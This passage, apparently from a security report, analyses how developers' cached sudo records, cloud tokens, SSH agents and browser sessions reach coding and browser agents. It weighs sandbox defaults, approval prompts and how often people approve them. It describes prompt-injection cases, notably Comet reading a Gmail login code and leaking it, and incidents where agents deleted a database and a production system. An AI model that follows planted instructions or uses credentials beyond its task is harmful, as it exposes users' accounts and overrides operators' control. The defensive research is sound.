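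A company needs control over an agent's code to use session policies, so they suit agents it builds itself. With a ready-made coding agent, the company has to narrow the role beforehand, and if the developer uses the same role, a boundary on it would restrict the developer too. AWS's marks are more useful then, because policies can use them to limit the agent's MCP requests without affecting the developer's direct requests.

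Logs show which permissions an agent actually uses, which helps when its rights have grown over time. AWS recommends reviewing agent roles every quarter and removing permissions they no longer need. But an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds, and a quarterly review wouldn't undo a deletion.

On balance, the reply is persuasive for agents with a regular, well-defined job, such as cleaning up test servers. A company can leave permission for production deletions out of such an agent's role and have a person make them. The reply is weaker for a general coding assistant, because its developer can't easily predict what it will need and may grant too much access to avoid interruptions.

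Even a narrow role protects little if the agent can find a broader credential nearby, as the one that deleted PocketOS's database did.

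## Does a developer's elevation reach a coding agent in the terminal?

A developer's laptop usually holds several credentials that grant more access than the agent's task requires. Some work at any time, like the token the PocketOS agent found in a file. Others work only for a limited time after the developer types a password. The best known of these is the record that Unix sudo keeps.

By default, sudo's record reaches an agent only if the agent's commands run in the developer's own terminal session. Most of the other credentials reach any program that runs under the developer's account.

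### What sudo remembers

When a user types the correct password, sudo writes a record to a file and runs the command as root, the computer's administrator account. According to the manual page *sudoers_timestamp(5)* (Miller, 2023), the record includes the user, the terminal, the ID and start time of the terminal session, and the time of the latest sudo command. When the user runs sudo again, it looks for a matching record and doesn't ask for the password if that command was recent enough.

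Sudo's re-authentication window is five minutes unless an administrator or the operating system changes it. Datadog's *Require Re-Authentication When Using the sudo Command* notes that Debian and Ubuntu raise it to 15. Ubuntu has installed sudo-rs, a rewrite of sudo, by default since version 25.10, and the sudo-rs manual published by Arch Linux also gives 15 minutes.

Each sudo command restarts the timeout, according to Sudo (2022), the project's website. Suppose a developer on Ubuntu types the password at 10:00. If an agent that shares the record runs a sudo command at 10:10, the record expires at 10:25 instead of 10:15. An agent that installed a package every ten minutes would keep a 15-minute record valid all day, but a five-minute record would expire before the second package. Like GitHub's sudo mode, sudo has no overall timeout.

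### Same terminal or a new one

Each terminal window or tab normally has its own terminal device, and a program can create more of them, called pseudo-terminals, for the commands it runs. Debian's *SUDOERS(5)* describes a setting, `timestamp_type`, that determines which commands share a record:

- `tty`, the default, keeps one record for each terminal.
- `ppid` keeps one for each parent process, which is usually the shell where the person types commands.
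- `global` keeps one for all of the user's login sessions.

The table shows what happens if the developer types the sudo password at 10:00 and the agent runs a sudo command at 10:03.

| Where the agent's command runs | `tty` | `ppid` | `global` |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the developer's terminal session | **Succeeds** | Needs a password | **Succeeds** |
| In a new pseudo-terminal | Needs a password | Needs a password | **Succeeds** |
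| With no terminal | Fails | Fails | **Succeeds** |

The first row depends on the terminal that belongs to the session. An agent often captures a command's output instead of printing it on the screen. The command stays attached to the terminal in that case, but starting it in a new session detaches it.

Without a terminal, the `tty` setting works like `ppid`. The agent's command has a different parent from the developer's, so sudo finds no matching record and has no terminal where it can ask for the password. Under `global`, the developer's record matches anyway and the command runs as root. An administrator who chose `global` to save typing would therefore elevate every agent on the machine, including those without a terminal.

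The `ppid` setting separates an agent from its user even in a shared terminal, because the agent starts its commands from its own process. But some security rules forbid it. STIG Viewer's *The macOS system must configure sudoers timestamp type* (2026), part of a security checklist for macOS 26, requires `tty` so that someone who finds an unlocked computer has to enter a password in each new terminal window. The `tty` setting does not stop an agent from using the developer's elevation if the developer started it in the same window.

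Users of recent Ubuntu releases may be unable to change `timestamp_type`. Johnsson (2026), in *sudoers-rs nolonger seems to support timestamp_type*, reports that sudo-rs fixes it at `tty`, although the manual still mentions the option. In the forum thread *Sudo-rs is now default for Questing Quokka*, a user complained that sudo-rs rejected both `global` and a timeout that never expires. This was inconvenient for the user's scripts, but both settings are dangerous on a machine with agents.

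### Which row a real agent is in

Whether a developer's elevation reaches the agent varies between tools and even between versions of one tool. In *Agent is unable to use sudo due to no TTY*, a user of Cursor, the coding tool in the PocketOS case, wrote that its agent used to run an interactive shell. The user could enter the sudo password there, and the shell remembered it for a while. The user thus opened a separate elevation window for the agent. Later versions gave the agent no terminal, so its sudo commands failed.

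The user then had to copy every sudo command into a separate terminal and paste the result back. This keeps the elevation away from the agent, but the agent's commands still run as root because the developer runs them. The only protection is that the developer reads each command, probably less carefully by the twentieth.

A reply in another Cursor thread, *Agent won´t accept sudo pass anymore*, says the model refused to handle the password because it treated it as a leaked credential, and suggests opening a full terminal from the agent's command and typing the password there. This keeps the password from the model, which is good practice, but if the agent runs its next command in the same terminal, sudo won't ask for the password again until the record expires.

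Anthropic's and OpenAI's sandbox guides don't specify whether an agent's commands share the developer's terminal. A developer can check by entering the sudo password in the terminal where the agent runs and then asking the agent to run `sudo -n true`, with any sandbox turned off. The command changes nothing, and it fails if sudo would need a password.

### Shortening and clearing the record

An administrator can make sudo ask for a password every time by setting `timestamp_timeout` to 0, which the sudo project notes many sites do. A developer who installs ten packages with separate commands then types the password ten times. A negative value keeps sudo's authentication record until the computer restarts.

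A developer can keep sudo's re-authentication window and close it early with `sudo -k`. This cancels the record for the current terminal session, while `sudo -K` deletes the whole file and so affects every session, as todd explains in *Comparing -k and -K*, a message on the project's mailing list. Running `sudo -K` before starting an agent is a sensible habit, and so is using sudo in a different terminal window from the agent's.

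Some developers instead configure sudo never to ask for a password, either for one command or for all of them. This avoids the copying and pasting that Cursor users complained about, but it replaces a short window of root access with permanent access for anything that runs under the account.

Separate records protect well against an agent's ordinary mistakes, but much less well if prompt injection has given someone else control of the agent. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the guide to Claude Code's sandbox, warns against letting commands write to shell configuration files such as `.bashrc`, because other programs later run their contents. If an agent changes such a file, the commands it adds run in the next terminal the developer opens, where the developer may soon type a sudo password. Attackers were interested in these records long before coding agents existed, and *Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism*,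 an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack techniques, covers sudo's caching specifically.

### Other logins on the same machine

Both gcloud's tokens and AWS's long-term access keys are stored in files on the developer's computer, so an agent running under the developer's account can use them no matter which terminal the developer signed in from.

Temporary AWS credentials can work more like sudo's record. Developers often put them in environment variables, which a shell passes to the programs it starts. An agent started later from the same shell inherits the credentials, along with their MFA age, but an agent already running in another window doesn't.

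GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, can keep its token in the operating system's credential store, which protects the token if someone steals the disk. This makes little difference to an agent, which can run `gh` and have it fetch the token.

An **SSH agent** is a background program, with no AI in it, that keeps the developer's decrypted SSH keys in memory so that the developer doesn't have to type a passphrase for every connection. Other programs can't copy a key out of it, but any program running under the developer's account that can reach it can use it to sign a login.

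By default, OpenSSH's SSH agent holds a key until the developer removes it or the program stops. A passphrase typed at 9:00 may therefore give access to every server that accepts the key for the rest of the day, which makes this one of the longest elevation windows on the machine. When loading the key, developers can set a lifetime with `-t` or require confirmation for each use with `-c`. With `-c`, a coding agent's connection waits for a person to approve the use of the key, but the prompt doesn't show what the coding agent will do on the server.

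Password managers' command-line tools also let users run several commands after one unlock. Bitwarden's tool returns a session key, which users commonly store in an environment variable, so an agent started from that shell can read the vault until someone locks it. 1Password's tool can instead tie the user's approval to one terminal session, much as sudo does. An unlocked vault needs particular care because it may contain the passwords and one-time codes that all the other checks require.

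| Credential | How long it works by default | Which programs can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudo's record | 5 or 15 minutes after the latest sudo command | Those in the same terminal session |
| Temporary AWS credentials in environment variables | Up to 12 hours | Those that start from the same shell |
| gcloud login | 16 hours | Any under the account |
| AWS long-term access key in a file | Until someone deletes or deactivates it | Any under the account |
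| `gh` token | Until someone revokes it or it goes unused for a year | Any under the account |
| Key in an SSH agent | Until someone removes it or the program stops | Any under the account |
| Key in an SSH agent, with confirmation | One use for each confirmation | Any under the account, but a person has to agree |

So a developer who worries about sudo may be guarding the least dangerous credential on the list. From the company's perspective, root access on a laptop lets an agent do little that it couldn't already do with the developer's own files, whereas a cloud key can give it access to production.

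Help Net Security reports that 1Password, which sells tools for managing this kind of access, found that 40% of developers grant agents persistent access to systems or credentials. The article doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the question, so the figure is better evidence that the practice is common than of its exact rate.

### What sandboxes block and what they leave readable

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can do, whatever credentials are on the machine. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both use operating-system sandboxing, through Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

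Bubblewrap also stops the commands inside it from gaining extra privileges through programs such as sudo. An agent running in such a sandbox on Linux therefore can't use the developer's cached sudo credentials, even in the same terminal.

The defaults differ quite a lot. The table draws on Anthropic's guide and on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| Sandbox | On by default? | Where commands can write | What they can read | Network |
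|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No, the user turns it on | The project folder | Nearly the whole computer | Domains the user has approved |
| Codex on the developer's computer | Yes | The project and temporary folders, except some protected settings | Files outside the project too, unless the user denies access | Off |
| Codex in the cloud | Yes | OpenAI's container | The container, after setup has removed any configured secrets | Off while the agent works, unless the user turns it on |

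The weak point on a developer's own computer is read access. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can open the files where cloud tools and SSH store their credentials. The sandbox relies on its network limit to stop the command from using those credentials or sending them elsewhere. Anthropic stresses that the file and network limits depend on each other, since an agent with open network access could send out SSH keys.

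The network limit weakens as the user approves domains. Approving GitHub's API so the agent can open a pull request also allows every other API request that the developer's token permits, including one that changes a webhook. Anthropic's proxy checks the site's name but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish these requests.

Users can restrict which files the agent reads. In Claude Code, they can block the whole home directory and then allow the project folder again. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a similar feature for Codex, still in beta, and suggests exact paths for places such as the `.ssh` folder and patterns for files whose location varies between projects. An SSH agent needs its own rule because other programs can use it through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on one computer, without reading a key file. When Codex's network proxy is on, it allows only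 the sockets the user lists.

Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, but the built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. According to a University of Vermont guide updated in August 2026, blocking a folder in the sandbox doesn't stop the built-in Read tool from opening it. Users can also override the sandbox's read limits, but not a deny rule that an administrator sets in the permission system. A company that wants to keep agents away from credential files should therefore set both sandbox read limits and administrator deny rules.

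If the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux machine lacks bubblewrap, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it unless an administrator has changed that setting. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to run it outside. If the developer typed the sudo password at 10:00 in the terminal the agent shares, and at 10:03 approves the agent's request to run a sudo command outside the sandbox, sudo won't ask for the password again because it still has a record of the first entry. The developer's approval is then the only check between the agent and root. Administrators can turn off these requests.

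Codex also asks before a command leaves its sandbox, but the user can send such requests to a second AI agent for review. The reviewer's instructions cover destructive actions and attempts to find credentials, and it assesses how far the user has authorised a risky action. OpenAI says it uses this reviewer for its own staff, requires the sandbox, which rules out the "full access" mode other users can choose, and restricts network access to expected destinations. Automatic review avoids tiring people with prompts, but no person sees most of the requests, and a cached password would still let a command run with elevated privileges if the reviewer approved it by mistake.

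### The Kiro interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one region for 13 hours. The Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, one of whom said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening. The Decoder reports that the agent decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system.

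Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, according to the article quoted in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that Amazon would normally require.

Amazon disputes the newspaper's interpretation. It blames the interruption on user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

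The two accounts are compatible on the main point, which is that the role was too broad and an agent used it to do something its operator hadn't checked. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same system, but that doesn't show that a person would have. Amazon has published neither the agent's actions nor the engineer's instructions. The two sides disagree more sharply about a second incident. Amazon first replied that the incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

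Neither account mentions a sudo password, a recent MFA login or any other elevation the engineer had opened for a different purpose. On the published evidence, the agent had standing access through a role that already included the permission. The engineer may have authenticated to take on the role, but a shorter window wouldn't have helped if the agent acted soon afterwards.

The PocketOS deletion four months later more clearly involved standing access, because the token worked without anyone signing in. The Cursor reports, by contrast, describe a real elevation window in an agent's terminal but no damage.

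This pattern is roughly what one would expect from how long each kind of access lasts. A developer on Ubuntu who types a sudo password twice in an eight-hour day, and runs nothing else with sudo, has an open sudo record for 30 of 480 minutes, about 6% of the day, and only in the terminal where they typed it. A token in a file is available for all 480 minutes and to every agent on the machine. Two incidents are too few to estimate how often either kind of access causes harm, and both became public because something important broke. If an agent misused an open sudo record on one laptop, the press would be unlikely to report it.

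Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to production, among other safeguards. For an agent with a standing role, this protects more than any timeout would, because the review applies however recently the engineer authenticated.

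## Does a user's elevation reach an agent in the browser?

An agent working in the user's own browser profile shares any elevation the user gains there, because all windows and tabs of a profile share cookies. Opening a new browser window doesn't prevent this, whereas a developer can keep a coding agent from using sudo's record of a recent authentication by working in a different terminal window. An agent in a separate profile or a remote browser generally doesn't share the elevation unless the user answers a re-authentication prompt in that browser.

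### Whose cookies the agent uses

Several of the best-known browser agents work in the user's own profile, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Codex extension for Chrome. In *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI recommends its extension for sites that need a signed-in browser, such as Gmail and Salesforce. When Gemini runs in the user's own copy of Chrome, it can use every site where the user is signed in, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop, send email and manage calendars through the user's accounts, according to the newsletter AI Central.

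With all of these, the webhook deletion at 10:20 goes through on GitHub's side, as in the earlier timeline.

The ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser with its own cookies. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that this browser doesn't use the user's Chrome profile, so a sudo window opened in Chrome wouldn't reach the agent. But the user can sign in to the built-in browser too, and answering a sudo prompt there would elevate the agent. ChatGPT may also suggest switching to Chrome to use an existing login, which could move the agent into a session that is already elevated.

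If a user gives the agent a second Chrome profile, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends one without access to sensitive accounts such as banking. OpenAI's extension works in the profile where the user installed it, so installing it only in the second profile should keep it out of the first.

A remote browser runs on the AI company's computers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one that keeps its own cookies and can work after the user turns off their own computer. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that users have been able to sign in to websites through it since 25 August 2026. The login then stays available for later tasks until it expires.

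A sudo window in the user's own browser doesn't reach the cloud browser. But if the user answers a GitHub prompt in the cloud browser at 10:00 and shuts the laptop at 10:05, the agent can continue in the elevated session, and each protected action restarts the two-hour window. The user can end this by clearing GitHub's data in the cloud browser's settings, which signs the agent out. It is unclear whether signing in to GitHub also starts sudo mode. If it does, the agent would have an elevated session from the start.

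Google's Gemini Spark, an agent for longer tasks, can use a local or a remote browser. If the user closes the computer during a task, Spark may move from the local browser to a remote one. It would then lose the user's elevation and have to stop at any login page until the user took over.

| Where the agent works | Examples | Does a window opened in the user's ordinary browser reach it? | Does a prompt answered in the agent's browser elevate it? |
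|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own profile | Claude in Chrome, OpenAI's Chrome extension, Gemini in local Chrome, Comet | Yes | Yes, it is the same browser |
| A separate profile on the same computer | ChatGPT's built-in browser, a second Chrome profile | No | Yes |
| A remote browser | ChatGPT's cloud browser, Gemini Spark's remote browser | No | Yes, and the agent may work on after the user leaves |

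The table applies to services that attach elevation to a session, as GitHub does. An Azure role that a user activates belongs to the account, so it would reach an agent in any of these browsers.

A website could also refuse sudo mode to an agent in ChatGPT's cloud browser, much as an AWS policy can refuse marked requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that this browser adds a cryptographic signature to its requests, so that websites can verify that they came from ChatGPT. OpenAI offers the signature mainly to help websites let the traffic in, but they could also use it to identify which sessions to refuse. It wouldn't help with an agent in the user's own Chrome, whose requests come from an ordinary browser.

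OpenAI's own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, previously offered a stricter option, a logged-out mode in which, according to OpenAI, the agent used no existing cookies. The agent therefore had no session to elevate. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that Atlas stopped working on 9 August and that OpenAI has since brought many of its features to the Chrome extension, which has about 7 million users. Many of them may now share a profile with an agent, though the figure doesn't measure how many use the extension to control websites.

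### What the agents do at sensitive steps

While a re-authentication window is open, the agent's own rules may be the only check left. Agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ask for the user's approval at some steps, but the steps differ by company.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In the manual mode, Claude proposes a plan and, once the user approves it, acts independently within it but asks again before sensitive steps. In the automatic mode, which is the default in the side panel for Claude Cowork, a classifier compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match. In the third mode, Claude acts without any automatic checks.

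In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information. Anthropic also forbids it from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting emails, files or messages. In the third mode, these rules presumably depend on Claude's training, because no separate check runs.

Google asks for confirmation more often. Its list of steps that Gemini should confirm includes sending messages, changing the user's data, submitting web forms and scheduling events. For financial transactions, new accounts and terms of service, Gemini may ask the user to take over and finish the step.

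Most of these confirmations depend on Gemini recognising that a step is sensitive. 9to5Google reports that Chrome checks a fixed list before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites, but that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or message. The fixed list is more reliable against prompt injection because a page that misleads the model can't change the list. An agent that has misread a page could also fail to recognise that its next click is sensitive.

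OpenAI separates permission to use a website from permission to take certain actions there. By default, ChatGPT asks before it uses a new website, and the user can choose to always allow that site. On GitHub, that approval would cover both reading a bug report and opening the webhook settings. The cloud browser is designed to ask again before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment. According to OpenAI's guide to the tools that websites can offer ChatGPT, ChatGPT also asks immediately before it sends sensitive information, even on a site the user has already approved.

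| Step | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT's cloud browser | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Not allowed | Asks first | Asks, or hands the final step to the user |
| Deleting or changing data | No permanent deletion of emails, files or messages | Asks if the change is hard to reverse | Asks first |
| Giving others access | Asks first | Asks if it creates an account commitment | Not on Google's list, though it may count as changing data |
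| Passwords | 1Password can fill them in | The user types them into a secure form | Google Password Manager can fill them in, with permission |

Suppose the user asks each agent to tidy up an old project's settings, and each decides at 10:20 to delete the webhooks. Gemini should ask for confirmation, because it would be changing the user's data. ChatGPT in the cloud browser should also ask, provided it recognises that the deletion is hard to reverse. Claude might not ask, since Anthropic doesn't list webhooks among the things Claude must not delete, and a classifier could reasonably classify the deletion as part of "tidy up". But Claude should stop before authorising a third-party application.

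None of these products normally requires the user to keep watching. Atlas paused on some sites, such as those of financial institutions, until it confirmed that the user was watching, and OpenAI describes a similar "watch mode" in its earlier ChatGPT agent. The cloud browser is marketed partly on its ability to work while the user is away. Google calls monitoring the most important protection for its users, but it also provides a browser that keeps working after they close the computer.

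### Handing over the password

All three companies keep passwords away from the model. The cloud browser's sign-in form sends passwords directly to the remote browser after a second model has checked the page for signs of phishing. Google Password Manager and 1Password can fill in a login without showing it to Gemini or Claude. This is a sensible precaution. Hossen cites research in which pages presented a login as a necessary step and agents submitted their users' credentials to the attacker.

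However, keeping the password secret doesn't show that a person is present. Google lets users give Gemini permission to sign in to a particular site, which lasts until they remove it. Google describes this permission only for signing in, but GitHub also accepts a password at a sudo prompt. If the password manager filled in that prompt too, the agent could open a new elevation window with nobody at the computer.

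### Codes that the agent can read

An agent that can read its user's email may not need a password to log in to the user's accounts. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a flaw that Brave, which makes a rival browser, found in Comet in July 2025. Brave's researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, its assistant followed the instructions. It requested a login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and posted it where an attacker could see it.

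The emailed code showed only that someone or something could read the account owner's mailbox. Before browser agents, that was reasonable evidence that the owner had asked to log in, but an agent in the same browser can now read the mailbox too.

Perplexity's first fix, released two days after Brave's report, was incomplete. The flaw appeared fixed on 13 August, but after publishing the details a week later, Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully prevented such attacks. Brave recommended that browsers separate agents from ordinary browsing and always ask the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, by a co-author of the disclosure, credits OpenAI with adopting several of Brave's suggestions in Atlas.

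The same weakness could affect sudo mode. GitHub lets people who sign in through a social login answer the sudo prompt with a code sent to that login's email address. An agent that can open the mailbox could read the code, enter it and start its own elevation window. It could do this without an attacker's instructions, because fetching the code is an obvious way to finish a task that has stopped at the prompt. Anthropic's rule about entering sensitive information might make Claude ask the user first, but GitHub couldn't tell whether it had.

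Users can avoid this by keeping the mailbox out of the agent's profile. For sensitive actions, a service could require a touch on a security key instead of an emailed code, since an agent can't supply that touch by reading a page.

According to Particle's *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix*, the security company Zenity showed that a malicious calendar entry could lead Comet to take over a user's 1Password vault, but only if the 1Password extension was installed and unlocked. An unlocked vault is similar to an open sudo window in that the attack depends on access the user has already opened. 1Password responded in January 2026 with an advisory and options for tighter settings.

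### How often prompt injection succeeds

Anthropic has published the most detailed attack figures for a browser agent, and the success rates have fallen steeply. When it announced its pilot in August 2025, it reported testing 123 attacks in 29 scenarios (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one, a malicious email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's email without asking. On a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, Anthropic reported that the success rate fell from 35.7% to 0%.

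In November 2025, Anthropic tested the extension against an adaptive attacker, a program that tries and combines many techniques known to work. This is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, and real attackers can also try again after a failure.

By 2026, the attacks in the original evaluation no longer worked on Anthropic's newest models, even without extra safeguards, so the company retired that evaluation. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results from a replacement that uses stronger attacks from professional testers. The rates count only attacks that reached the model, since an agent sometimes never opens the page with the malicious text. The safeguards are probes, which scan incoming content for signs of an attack, and the classifier that checks each action.

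| Test | Before the safeguards | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 attacks in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| August 2025, four browser-specific attack types | 35.7% | 0% |
| 2026, professional testers, Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (probes only) |
| 2026, professional testers, Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2026, professional testers, Claude Fable 5 | Not published | 0.3% |

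Better models account for much of the improvement. Without safeguards, the rate for Opus 5 was less than a quarter of the rate for Opus 4.5, and the probes available in November 2025 barely helped Opus 4.5. Anthropic's safety guide also gives a rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8, from an internal test that combines known techniques, but that figure isn't comparable with those in the table because the attacks were different.

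The zeros are hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts. A rate that rounds to 0.3% requires at least 286 attempts, and if Anthropic made only that many against Opus 5, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1%. Anthropic also warns that the risk isn't zero.

Independent tests are less reassuring, though they mostly show that an attack can work, not how often it does. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy hired by Perplexity, describes four attack techniques in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). Each led Comet to send a user's Gmail messages to an attacker after the user asked for a page summary. Trail of Bits ran the audit before Perplexity released the features more widely. Researchers at the University of Washington studied seven browsers with agents and found that four weakened the same-origin policy,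 which keeps one website from reading another's data. They carried out an attack on Atlas and found the conditions for similar attacks in Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Comet.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity showed attacks that needed no click from the user. Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists Microsoft Edge, Claude, Gemini, Comet and Atlas among the affected products. The attacks on Claude in Chrome and Atlas led to account takeovers, phishing and unauthorised Amazon purchases. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that the vulnerabilities remained unpatched although Zenity had notified Anthropic and OpenAI months earlier. These results can be consistent with Anthropic's low attack success rates, because a demonstration needs only one working attack.

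Every attack in Hossen's experiment succeeded. That looks much worse than Anthropic's results, but Hossen's agents had no defence beyond the model itself. The attack success rate for a less protected agent could be closer to Hossen's figure than to Anthropic's.

### From an attack rate to a deleted webhook

An attack on a protected action succeeds only if the agent reads the malicious text, the agent follows it despite the safeguards, and the service accepts the request. Anthropic's rates measure the second step. Sudo mode affects the third, but only while the re-authentication window is closed.

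Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent reads 20 malicious pages in a year and each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success is about 18%. If the user's elevation window is open a quarter of the time, and a re-authentication prompt stops every attack when the window is closed, the chance falls to about 5%. Even a long window therefore gives some protection, but not if the agent's own work keeps it open all day.

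The rates also leave out mistakes that involve no attacker, such as an agent deleting the webhooks because it misunderstood "tidy up". The overall figures don't show which actions the attacks caused, either. Anthropic classes the remaining successes against Fable 5 as low-severity, but it doesn't report how often attacks led to changes like those on GitHub's list, such as adding an SSH key.

Some defences wouldn't notice an attack that stays within one site. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reply to a GitHub bug report whose text tells the agent to click a link instead. If the text told the agent to change a webhook, the instruction and the action would both be on GitHub, so no data would have to move between sites. *SPIDES* (2026) identifies this gap in a defence that asks for approval only when an agent moves data between sites, and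 notes that most defences in use are probabilistic. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even very low failure rates are unacceptable for agents with access to email, banking or company systems.

That is a good reason for the service to make its own check. Hossen proposes a server-side check that compares the request with what the user authorised when someone approves access or registers a webhook. It needs no change to the model or its instructions. Unlike a sudo window, it would still distinguish an authorised webhook from an unauthorised one twenty minutes after the user typed a password.

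### A test of the open window

No published test appears to have measured how often browser agents take gated actions while a user's elevation window is open. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes benchmarks that measure application responses, agents' tool use, task outcomes or attack detection, but none that vary how recently the user authenticated. Hossen's experiment comes closest, but its test site never required re-authentication.

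Researchers could test this by building a site with a two-hour sudo window and comparing three groups of runs. In the first, the window would be closed. In the second, the user would have opened it twenty minutes earlier, for a different action, in the browser profile the agent uses. The third would be the same as the second, except that the user would have opened the window in another profile. Each group would include ordinary tasks, vague ones such as tidying up settings, and pages with planted instructions. The server would record every protected action, so the results wouldn't depend on what the agent reported.

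Comparing the first two groups would show how much the prompt protects when it appears, and the third would test whether a separate profile keeps the agent out. Researchers should also run each product once with a simulated user who refuses every confirmation and once with one who accepts them all, since real users will be somewhere in between. Some runs should let the agent read the mailbox that receives the codes. About 300 runs without an unauthorised action would put the true rate below roughly 1% for a given combination of product and task.

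Users can test whether their elevation reaches their agent. After answering a GitHub re-authentication prompt in the browser they share with the agent, they can ask it to open the settings of an existing webhook, which also require elevation. If the page opens without another prompt, the agent has the user's elevation. Viewing the page doesn't change the webhook, but it restarts the two-hour window.

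## Do people judge repeated prompts with care?

A fresh check on every dangerous action works only if the person answering notices when an action is wrong. In that case, removing the elevation window is worth the interruptions, but if people approve out of habit, the extra prompts take time and stop few wrong actions. A short window has the same weakness on a busy day, when it also prompts often.

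Most of the recent evidence comes from permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks its user to approve a command or a file change. Users answer these prompts with a click, but a sudo prompt needs a password, a code or a touch, so the results apply only indirectly to sudo mode.

### Warnings and push requests

The concern that people stop judging repeated prompts carefully predates AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) cites research showing that people can pay less attention to a security warning after seeing it repeatedly, an effect called habituation. It also cites studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and had limited understanding of them. Showing fewer prompts would therefore fix only part of the problem, because someone who reads an unclear request can still misjudge it.

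In an MFA push fatigue attack, someone who has stolen a password repeatedly tries to log in, and each attempt sends an approval request to the owner's phone. The owner may eventually approve one by mistake or to make the requests stop. Uber reported such an intrusion in 2022, in which a contractor accepted a login after repeated requests.

Typing in a number from the login screen, as GitHub's app requires, protects well against a stranger, because the owner can't see the stranger's screen. It helps less with an agent in the owner's browser, because the number appears on the owner's own screen and the owner can type it without asking why the prompt appeared.

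### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many people click reflexively, but acknowledges that most of the requests are probably safe.

The approval rate can't show whether people judge prompts with care, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and users reject 3% of the safe ones because they want something done differently. A user who caught every dangerous request would approve 96.9% of all requests, compared with 97.0% for a user who caught none.

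Some evidence suggests that most requests are sound. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and Anthropic counts those blocks as false alarms. OpenAI reports that Codex's AI reviewer, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), approves around 99% of the requests it reviews. A careful human might well approve a similar share.

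Anthropic reports that users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently don't approve everything an agent shows them. But a plan is easier to understand than a command and gives users more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't show that they read commands carelessly.

### Planting a dangerous request

Anthropic tested people with a permission request they ought to refuse. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

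Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's auto mode, which has a second model check each action instead of asking the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused six that auto mode allowed, and both allowed the remaining 110.

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would explain that fall, but not why roughly five in six testers approved the command early on. Anthropic doesn't state whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would partly explain their lower refusal rate.

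The absolute figure could also be too low for real work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. But people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic used the result to justify changing its product's default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

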